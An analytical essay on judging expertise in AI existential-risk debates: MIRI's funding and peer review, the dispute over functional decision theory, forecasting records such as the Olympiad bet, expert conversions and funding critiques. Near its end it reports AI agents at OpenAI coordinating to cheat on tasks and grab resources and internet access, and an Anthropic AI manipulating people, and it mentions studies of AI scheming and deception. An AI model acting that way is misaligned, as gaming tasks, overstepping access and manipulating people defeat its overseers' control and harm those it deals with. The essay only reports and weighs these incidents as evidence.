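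Open Philanthropy rejected the larger grant but gave MIRI $500,000. It was unsure of its verdict because few people were clearly qualified to assess the work. It also wanted more researchers and a wider range of approaches in the field, and it thought MIRI deserved support for having described the problem of giving AI the right values in detail as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention. Another aim was to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. The foundation remained unconvinced of the value of MIRI's research and was troubled that only one recent recruit had much hands-on experience of machine learning, so citing the grant as an endorsement of that research misreads it.

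A year later, Open Philanthropy announced a further $3.75 million for MIRI over three years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). An important reason was that a highly regarded machine learning researcher had reviewed the logical induction result very positively. MIRI had by then written up the result, so a specialist could read it. MIRI researchers also had some success with ordinary reviewers in this period. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* reports that, at a conference on uncertainty in AI, two of them and an Oxford colleague presented a paper that solved a longstanding problem in game theory.

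These assessments show that MIRI's researchers could do competent and occasionally excellent technical work. They provide little evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, because none of the five results was about that claim.

### Refereeing "Functional Decision Theory"

Philosophers who study rational choice have been assessing another part of MIRI's work, its decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) sets out a successor to the theory that Muehlhauser had wanted a journal to publish. Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. Referees normally keep their reports private, but Schwarz published his in *On Functional Decision Theory* because Yudkowsky and Soares were well-known outsiders and he wanted to explain why their theory had made so little headway among philosophers.

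One of his examples illustrates his complaint. A demon who is very good at predicting people's choices shows someone two transparent boxes. The left one contains $1,000. The right one contains $1 million if the demon predicted that the person would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. The person may take only the right box or both.

According to causal decision theory, the most popular account, a person should consider only what their choice can cause. The money is already in the boxes, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one. But people who take both tend to find the right-hand box empty. If the demon is correct 99% of the time, people disposed to take one box get $990,000 on average, and those disposed to take both get $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that taking one box is rational. In their theory, a person should ask what would happen if the right decision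 procedure, which the demon has in effect predicted, recommended taking one box, rather than what would happen if they took one box.

Schwarz thinks this advice is "insane" when someone can see what is in the boxes. But he accepts that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises, and says he rarely finds published papers convincing. He had other reasons for not accepting the paper as it stood. He thought it made a significant point, but was unclear, did not properly relate its ideas to earlier work and did not support its main claims with coherent arguments.

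The most serious gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's theory was in its central step, which involves considering what would happen if a decision procedure recommended something other than what it does. What a procedure recommends in a given situation is a mathematical fact, like the output of a function, so this step requires supposing that a mathematical falsehood is true. Mathematicians do this when they assume that there is a largest prime number and derive a contradiction, but anything follows from a contradiction. By that rule, if the procedure recommended taking both boxes, the right box would be empty and would also contain $1 million. The theory needs a different rule, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that finding one was its main open question.

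Schwarz also found that the paper slid between different versions of the theory and failed to mention similar proposals by the philosophers Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. He replied to its repeated claim that people who follow the theory do better than others by saying that this depends on how one measures success. Someone known never to pay blackmailers is less likely to be blackmailed, but someone already facing a demand for $1 does better by paying.

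Schwarz recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revision. He says that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and that the authors' position outside academia was not the reason for the rejection. Schwarz is not a neutral judge of his own fairness, but he published his main complaints, which any reader can check against the preprint. They also show what reviewers add, since readers who already liked the theory had less reason to ask about Fisher and Gauthier.

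*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented functional decision theory in a leading journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*, along with new counterexamples to causal decision theory and its main rival. Levinstein is an academic philosopher, and his knowledge of the field's literature and conventions may explain the paper's acceptance, but so may better writing or different referees. Soares's lack of a doctorate did not prevent publication, which is evidence against the claims that journals are closed to people without doctorates or that their ideas are worthless.

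Publication didn't settle whether functional decision theory is right. The philosopher William MacAskill argues against it in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, and notes that many people in Yudkowsky's circle take the theory very seriously while academic decision theorists do not. A LessWrong author replied point by point to Schwarz in *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*. In a comment on a more recent attack, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a defender of the theory wrote that many of the most accomplished philosophers now work at AI companies and similar places, and that a good number of them accept some form of it. If so, the dispute is partly about which philosophers count as specialists.

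### Forums, prizes and fellowships

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions to learn how AI safety researchers decide among themselves what counts as knowledge. They argue that several overlapping groups, drawn together by ideas such as effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources), have merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. In this community, recruitment and research reinforce each other. In the paper's opening example, a student reads *Superintelligence*, joins the online forums, chooses a career in AI and then takes part in the same discussions that led to that choice.

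In AI safety, forum readers, prize judges and career advisers do some of the work that examiners and editors do elsewhere. Readers decide which posts get attention, judges decide which answers deserve money, and advisers steer people towards particular problems. There are also fellowships. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. So AI safety researchers do have credentials, but outsiders may not know what these are worth.

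The people who judge this work often know one another and share a few funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, and is also the main funder of the publication Transformer. Transformer cites a 2025 paper warning that a small, close-knit and overlapping group of authors had written most of the studies reporting "scheming" by AI models, and that people worried about rogue AI may read too much into what models do. The paper compares these studies with research from 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language, in which hopeful scientists over-interpreted the animals' signs.

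Academic fields, like the AI safety community, are close-knit, and their members review one another's papers and grants. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the AI safety community works, but they don't test whether it makes more mistakes than other fields. Their study supports discounting agreement within the community, for the same reason that Goldman discounts agreement among a guru's followers, but it gives no reason to think that any particular finding is false.

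*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct in response to the community's reliance on trust and reputation. Researchers would have to make the materials behind their claims public and document their tests, so that a stranger could check the work. For experiments, this might do more good than peer review, because reviewers rarely have time to rerun them. It would help less with arguments about superintelligence, where the reasoning is already public and people disagree about the premises.

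### Safety research at the main conferences

Mainstream researchers can no longer ignore AI safety. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, now calls it a "super, super hot topic" among students. By 2025 there was enough peer-reviewed work on AI safety for a systematic survey, *AI Safety for Everyone*. The survey leaves out preprints and forum posts, and its limitations section notes that safety research often appears first in preprints.

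Some AI safety research still bypasses the main conferences. According to the publication Transformer, some language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, ignore academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. Even so, the charge that AI safety has no peer-reviewed research is out of date. But a reviewer who accepts a paper on an experiment in which a model deceived its testers is not endorsing the conclusion that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

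### MIRI's turn to the public

While AI safety was gaining ground in universities, MIRI was moving away from research. According to its strategy update, MIRI first worked on Friendly AI, then concentrated on building a community from about 2006 to 2012, turned to Agent Foundations in 2013, and in 2017 began a programme that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and in 2023 shifted its efforts towards policy and communications.

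MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public had taken the warnings more seriously than the leaders expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gives the new objective as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Some technical research would continue, according to *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024).

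Stopping research that isn't working makes sense, and MIRI was unusually frank about the failure. But its best-known work now goes straight to general readers, who are less able than referees to spot a missing step in an argument. In the update, one dissenter within MIRI argued for continuing to put research first, on the grounds that stronger technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments and aimed at government science advisers, regulators and AI companies, were needed more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

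Lack of time doesn't fully explain why MIRI chose otherwise. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away. Nine years may be too short to solve the technical problem, but several papers could go through peer review in that time.

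## Judging uncredentialed forecasters by their track record

Someone who isn't qualified to referee MIRI's papers can still check whether its staff's predictions came true. A degree shows that a person has learned what their teachers knew, but a good record of predictions is more direct evidence that they can tell what will happen, wherever they learned to do it. This is why Goldman thought such a record might be the best evidence of expertise.

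Credentials are also little help when the people who disagree all have them. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock wondered what "expert" could mean in that case, and went on to score people's predictions. The best performers became known as superforecasters, a title based on results that requires no degree.

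### What makes a record usable

A prediction counts only if the forecaster made it before anyone knew the outcome. Yudkowsky's 10% estimate for his Harry Potter story fails this test. The prediction also has to be clear enough that people who disagree about AI can agree on whether it came true.

Judging forecasters by their track record requires counting their misses as well as their hits. A person who guesses 100 coin tosses will get about 50 right. An admirer can make that person look clairvoyant by listing only ten of the correct guesses, and a critic can make them look incompetent by listing only ten of the wrong ones.

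Even a complete record means little unless you know what other people were predicting at the time. Someone who has predicted every January since 1946 that there would be no nuclear war that year has always been right, but nearly everyone else has been right about this too.

When forecasters give probabilities, there are standard ways to score them. Let $p$ be the probability that a forecaster gave an event, and let $o$ be 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is

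$$(p-o)^2$$

and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The log score is $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, and again lower is better. It punishes confident mistakes more heavily. If an event happens, people who gave it 10% and 1% have Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.98, which are fairly close, but log scores of 3.3 and 6.6. Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by saying what they really believe.

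Most of Yudkowsky's early statements about the future can't be scored this way because he made them in essays and didn't attach probabilities. Readers have had to judge them more loosely.

### Garfinkel's essay

The best-known attempt to judge an uncredentialed forecaster this way is *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), which argued that Yudkowsky's record was mixed at best and that he tended to hold dramatic views too confidently. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published it that June, soon after Yudkowsky had written that humanity could hope only to "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought this claim was frightening people more than it should, especially newcomers who took Yudkowsky's word for it.

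Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. He also thought some people made too much of Yudkowsky's lack of credentials.

Garfinkel's oldest example is about nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought that someone was virtually certain to misuse it and that it could destroy the planet, so he wanted superintelligence to come first. Garfinkel understands this to be a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded.

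The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) also uses this example, but says that Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. The passage Garfinkel quotes gives 2010 as the date for the technology and no date for the destruction. It was still a bad forecast, but not far from what other enthusiasts were saying, since Yudkowsky believed that Eric Drexler, the field's best-known advocate, was then suggesting 2013.

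In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute planned a new programming language, Flare, for the project. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language could realistically handle. Garfinkel found little sign that the work from those years had been useful to later AI.

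He considers his next example more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team going into a basement with a few deep insights and coming out with an AI able to reprogram itself. Hanson asked whether he meant that economic output might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky said this sounded wrong except at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. Before that, he expected the AI to take some years to reach a critical point and then improve by two to six orders of magnitude.

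His reasons included the small size of the human genome, which fits in less than a gigabyte, and the large gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees, which he attributed to a small difference in brain structure. Garfinkel thought these reasons were much too weak for such an extreme forecast. Hanson had put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge, and progress since then has needed huge amounts of computing power and data. But in the same debate, Hanson praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

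Garfinkel also complains that Yudkowsky treated his early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive and later relied on a theorem about rational choice that may have little bearing on how AI systems will behave. These complaints don't really belong in a track record, because only readers who already agree with Garfinkel about the arguments will agree that these were mistakes, whereas anyone could see by 2011 that nanotechnology had not arrived.

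Garfinkel was most troubled that Yudkowsky had apparently never taken these misses into account in public. Yudkowsky had disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, but mainly because it ignored how hard it would be to give an AI the right goals, which is a different error from predicting too much too soon. Garfinkel concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

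### Replies to Garfinkel

Garfinkel openly chose examples that made Yudkowsky look bad. He thought this was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. That justifies publishing the list, which shows that Yudkowsky has more than once been both very confident and badly mistaken about dangerous technology. But the list leaves out most of what he got right, so it can't show how often he is wrong.

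Yudkowsky's youth is a good excuse for some of this, since few people would want an employer to judge them at 45 by what they wrote at 20. Garfinkel replies that the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles the later one about AI, and that Yudkowsky had thought hard about the subject by then. Youth doesn't excuse his claims in the debate with Hanson, when he was in his late twenties and had worked on AI for eight years.

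Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a more fundamental objection in the comments. He said that most people without embarrassing predictions have never made any big claims, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for those who open up new subjects. Yudkowsky had worried about superintelligence when hardly anyone else did, and many capable people later came to agree that it mattered. Ngo considered this stronger evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew a similar conclusion when he recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did, and that the least he could do was update his views.

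Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but said that whether his probabilities are accurate is a separate question, since someone can be the first to notice a danger and still exaggerate it.

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, and proposed correcting for it instead of ignoring him. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the main claims behind his research and Ngo is 10% sure. Ngo would halve the 90% to allow for overconfidence, then give the resulting 45% a weight of 30% and his own view the other 70%:

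$$0.3\times 45\% + 0.7\times 10\% = 20.5\%$$

By this calculation, Yudkowsky's opinion doubles the estimate but leaves it far below his own. The method is sensible, though Ngo chose the halving and the 30% for illustration. Yudkowsky's full record of predictions could help set those numbers, unlike a list of only his worst ones.

Another commenter explained why the exact probability matters. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing other extinction risks, such as engineered pandemics, helps only in the one case in 10,000 where people survive AI. Someone who believes this should value that prevention 10,000 times less than if AI posed no extinction risk. At 50%, the value falls only by half.

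None of this bears on whether Yudkowsky's arguments are right. Garfinkel says that his own essay mostly doesn't discuss those arguments, and that Yudkowsky has often warned people against deferring too much. The Guardian's reviewer brings up the nanotechnology forecast but warns that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

### The Olympiad forecasts

At least one of Yudkowsky's recorded predictions meets most of the conditions for a fair test. In November 2021 he discussed how AI would progress with Paul Christiano, who had reviewed MIRI for Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky expected sudden leaps and Christiano expected steadier improvement. They looked for an event on which they disagreed and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six hard problems for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

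*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) recorded the forecasts the following February. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and Christiano treated this as 16% because Yudkowsky didn't raise it when invited to. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

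In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced models that had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025).

The wording was somewhat ambiguous. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest, as he explained in a note on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

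The table shows scores for both men, a commenter who gave 30%, and an early price on the same market, taken after one trader had pushed it down from 58%.

| Forecast | Probability of gold | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 3.64 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 2.64 |
| Commenter | 30% | 0.49 | 1.74 |
| Early market price | 40% | 0.36 | 1.32 |

Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, but both thought a gold medal unlikely, and both scored worse than a coin toss would have. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than Yudkowsky's 16%. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would have sided with him, so Yudkowsky may have forecast better than most academics but worse than most people working in deep learning.

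Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so he leads by exactly one bit on the log score. Someone who had trusted the two equally and treated this as a clean test would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have led by only about an eighth of a bit, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%.

Christiano agreed with a critic that doubling anyone's weight would be unreasonable, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question for more than a few hours. Even with perfectly clean questions of this kind, it would take a long time to tell which of them was the better forecaster. If Yudkowsky's 16% were correct for a long series of independent events, and Christiano said 8% each time, Yudkowsky would gain about 0.05 bits per question on average, so it would take roughly 87 questions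 to favour him by 20 to 1. Telling forecasters apart can also be hard in practice. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters finished a whole season only 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of AI programs, a gap that could easily have been chance.

The medal also depended on which problems came up. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Neither model solved the sixth, as Christiano would have expected. He had said his real conviction was about the hardest problems, because a lucky set of easier ones might be enough for gold.

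Christiano had also written beforehand that a gold medal might raise the probability he gave to a sudden takeoff in AI ability from 30% to 50%. Stating this in advance is good practice, because people who have just lost a bet are tempted to decide that it never mattered.

### How credentialed forecasters did

Yudkowsky's failed predictions would count heavily against him if people with degrees in machine learning had done much better. At first they seemed to have done well. Katja Grace's 2016 survey had also asked researchers to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that overall the researchers had got the pace of progress "just right".

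In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what company leaders predicted would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

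The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd himself had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had predicted the progress in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

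Todd includes his own misses, which makes his account more believable. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September. He did better at forecasting the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability. Most forecasters expected AI to reach tasks that take a person three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April, and Todd's forecast of six hours looked on track.

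Other groups were more accurate. Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast for AI's score on FrontierMath was 40%, while the actual score was 40.7%. But the same forecasters underestimated AI's score on Cybench, a test of hacking, by 20 percentage points.

Results like these are less independent than they look. When AI improves faster than expected, it tends to do so on many tests at once, so ten high guesses that turn out right should not count as ten separate successes. Eighteen months of rapid progress will also make anyone who always expects rapid progress look accurate. In 2001, Yudkowsky predicted faster progress than occurred, and his forecasts would have scored terribly over the following decade.

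A forecaster's score also depends on how late predictions are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic. It lists five settled predictions, of which only the one about an Olympiad gold came true. The misses include Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

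These comparisons don't support the idea that a credential in AI makes someone reliable about its future. Superforecasters, who have a proven record in geopolitics, did worse on AI than the AI experts, so a good record doesn't always carry over to a new subject.

### Speed and extinction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who trained in philosophy, has one of the best records of forecasting AI progress. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* describes how he reviewed his August 2021 essay about the next five years. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the essay's technical forecasts mostly held up. Kokotajlo expected chatbots to start writing notes to themselves while they worked, and then to become agents. His forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. He predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps,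 and neither happened as he described.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, shows the same pattern. Todd estimates that actual progress has been 70–90% as fast as the scenario described, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. But in the scenario, China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and Nardo notes that they still compete with one another.

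A forecaster who is right about every AI benchmark could still be wrong about extinction, which depends on far more than the speed of progress. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says that Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

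Suppose a listener thinks superintelligence is 50% likely this century and, if built, would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. The listener's estimate of the overall risk is then 5%. If a forecaster with an excellent record on AI progress persuades the listener that superintelligence is certain, that estimate rises to 10%. It could go higher only if the listener also decided that faster progress makes superintelligence harder to control, for example because researchers have less time to prepare. That belief is reasonable, but benchmark scores can't establish it.

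Humanity's survival so far doesn't count against Yudkowsky and Soares either. They say that superintelligence would kill everyone, and nobody has built one. Someone who puts that risk at 99% and someone who puts it at 1% should both have expected to be alive in 2026, so being alive favours neither. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no one will be left to score the forecast. Christiano ran into this problem when he looked for predictions that Yudkowsky was really confident about. The two could not find a clear disagreement over such a prediction that would be settled before the end of the world.

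The AI company Mechanize calls forecasts of this sort of doom unfalsifiable, in an essay that a reader reposted on LessWrong as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. Mechanize has a stake in this because its critics say its work will destroy the world, but the complaint is partly fair, since nobody can safely test the whole forecast. People can still test parts of it, such as whether AI systems will seek resources that their developers never meant them to have.

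That part has done well. In their review of the year since the book appeared, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe how swarms of AI agents at OpenAI coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on their tasks and gain resources and internet access. In a similar incident at Anthropic, an AI manipulated people. Instrumental convergence predicts much of this behavior. The median respondent to Grace's 2023 survey had put the chance of power-seeking by AI below 50%.

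So Yudkowsky and Soares have some claim to have understood AI's behaviour better than the typical researcher. But the agents came nowhere near killing everyone, and people who put the risk of extinction at 5% or 10% could also have expected incidents like these. They are good evidence against anyone who said AI would never behave this way, but much weaker evidence for near-certain disaster.

Even the best forecasters may struggle with a question as unusual as extinction, which is very different from traditional forecasting questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI programs now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but says researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds.

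People who expect disaster can still say in advance what would change their minds. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that worried LessWrong readers seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in June 2025. Valentine admitted not knowing how to define that precisely, and after the summer of 2026 few people would say that nothing has changed. A commitment about control would be more useful than one about the speed of AI progress. Yudkowsky and his critics could each write down how often they expect the next generation of models to evade their developers' restrictions, then compare their answers with what the models do.

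## How the disputes affected the credibility of AI risk research

An AI researcher choosing a topic, a journalist looking for someone to interview and a senator planning a hearing rely more on reputation than on scored forecasts when deciding whom to believe. Disputes over the standing of Yudkowsky and Bostrom could therefore have put them off the whole subject, including research by people with conventional careers.

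Showing an effect on each group would require different evidence. For researchers, someone would have to find people who would have worked on AI risk but stayed away because of its best-known advocates. For journalists and the public, the best evidence would be an experiment that attributed the same warning to different people. The effect on lawmakers is easier to trace, because they announce whom they invite and often say who convinced them.

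### Before and after 2023

In 2023 more machine learning researchers publicly made the argument for AI risk, which had changed little. That May, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio told a Senate hearing in July that he too had revised his estimate. The one-sentence statement on extinction let hundreds of other researchers express the concern publicly without endorsing any particular book or blog.

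People who had objected only to the speakers' credentials now had no reason to reject the modest claim that the danger deserves serious attention. But the best-known critics did not change their minds. Etzioni, who in 2016 had wanted the public to hear from "the people who should really know", said in June 2023 that "hypothetical" was a polite word for what he thought of talk about existential risk. LeCun had recommended the discipline of a doctorate that spring, and by October he was accusing the heads of AI companies of lobbying for rules that suited them. This doesn't prove that the objection to credentials had been a pretext, since LeCun had given other reasons for his view all along.

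Surveys are a better guide to researchers' views than famous critics, who have public positions to defend. In Grace's surveys, the median estimate of the risk was 5% before and after the public warnings of 2023. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, and was 70% in 2023. Most of that rise came before ChatGPT, Hinton's resignation and the statement.

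The events of 2023 seem to have changed what researchers were willing to say in public more than what they believed. Many had apparently given the danger a small but real probability for years, while most academics, as Krueger recalled, treated the subject as very fringe. The surveys didn't include a question about why these researchers kept quiet, but they may not have wanted colleagues to associate them with Yudkowsky, or may have had nothing to add on a question far from their own work.

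### What an expert's change of mind is worth

Laypeople often find Hinton and Bengio more persuasive than someone who has always expected disaster. Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, argues that a change of mind can give an expert's word extra weight, even when the new view goes against the consensus, provided that the change seems to result from evidence and the expert shows no sign of bias. Someone who used to deny a claim presumably needed a reason to stop, whereas a lifelong believer might have believed it whatever the evidence.

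One of Bennington's two main examples is Richard Muller, a physicist who doubted climate change and later accepted that humans were the main cause. The other is Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who came to think that a piece of alien spacecraft might be orbiting near Jupiter. Loeb may have risked his reputation because he had very good evidence, or because he enjoyed the attention, in which case his conversion would deserve less weight.

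Hinton and Bengio do fairly well by this standard. They pointed to evidence anyone could see, the abilities of the new language models, and their conclusion reflected badly on their own life's work. They gained attention from it, but they were already famous. However, they mostly changed their minds about timing, so their conversion is good evidence that AI was improving faster than leading specialists had expected, which has turned out to be true. It is weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would turn against people.

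Reports of converts also tend to leave out the experts who saw the same evidence and weren't moved. Suppose that when a danger is real, 20% of the experts who dismiss it change their minds within a year, and that when it isn't, 5% do. Each convert then multiplies the odds that the danger is real by four, and each expert who stays put multiplies them by 80/95, or about 0.84. For two converts and eight who stay put, the result is

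$$\left(\frac{0.20}{0.05}\right)^{2}\times\left(\frac{0.80}{0.95}\right)^{8}\approx 16\times 0.25\approx 4$$

A listener who started with an estimate of 10% and heard only about the two converts would raise it to 64%. If the listener knew about all ten experts, the estimate would be 31%, the same as after hearing about only one convert. The calculation also treats the experts as independent, but Hinton and Bengio were not, since they were old colleagues reacting to the same systems.

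### From credentials to money

Once Turing Award winners were giving the warnings, it became less effective to dismiss people worried about AI risk as amateurs, and prominent critics talked more about who funded them. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors. They include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation Open Philanthropy gave by far the most, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud.

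As evidence that this money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. China and the United States differ in too many other ways for the poll to show that the money had this effect. The money also seems to have done little to make the public fear extinction. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, AI safety donors spent most of the past decade trying to persuade elite institutions, and the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

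Open Philanthropy answered Sacks by saying that AI has enormous potential and also poses unprecedented risks, which doesn't address how much influence its money has had. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a more direct reply. He said that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about, and that a risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it.

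Funding is still relevant, because counting organisations that share a funder overstates their independence. Weiss-Blatt goes further and calls the movement "top down", but Adelstein thinks Weiss-Blatt's own map, which includes hundreds of separate universities, nonprofits and blogs, shows a more fragmented movement.

The older objection continued alongside the newer one. Weiss-Blatt supplied the figures that Sacks used in 2025, and mocked Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story the following year. Some critics have since turned to the effects of the warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed "doomer" rhetoric after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Neither this charge nor LeCun's complaint about scaremongering bears on whether the warnings are true. Nobody seems to have counted how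 often critics used each objection before and after 2023, so the shift is an impression based on a few prominent people.

### Applying the same standard to both sides

Neither Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, nor Weiss-Blatt, who studies communication, has worked as an AI researcher. Anyone who dismisses Yudkowsky's view of the danger because he has never trained a model should dismiss Sacks's view for the same reason. Readers who distrust AI safety groups because of their donors should also consider Sacks's interest in his venture capital firm. Weiss-Blatt's lack of AI credentials doesn't undermine her funding research, because she can trace grants without knowing how a neural network works.

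Critics can't deny that Hinton has credentials in AI, so they argue that knowing how to build neural networks doesn't make him an authority on jobs or government. They also cite his failed prediction about radiologists. Limiting his authority this way is fair as long as they limit LeCun's in the same way. Others question Hinton's motives, including a newsletter that accused him of "vested industry interests."

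Supporters of AI safety can be just as inconsistent. When a critic mentions Yudkowsky's schooling, some say that credentials are irrelevant, but when a critic doubts the danger, they cite Hinton's Nobel Prize. They could defend both responses by saying that Hinton's prize is evidence of expertise, while Yudkowsky's lack of a degree is only an absence of evidence. They would then be accepting that Yudkowsky's unsupported claims should count for less than Hinton's.

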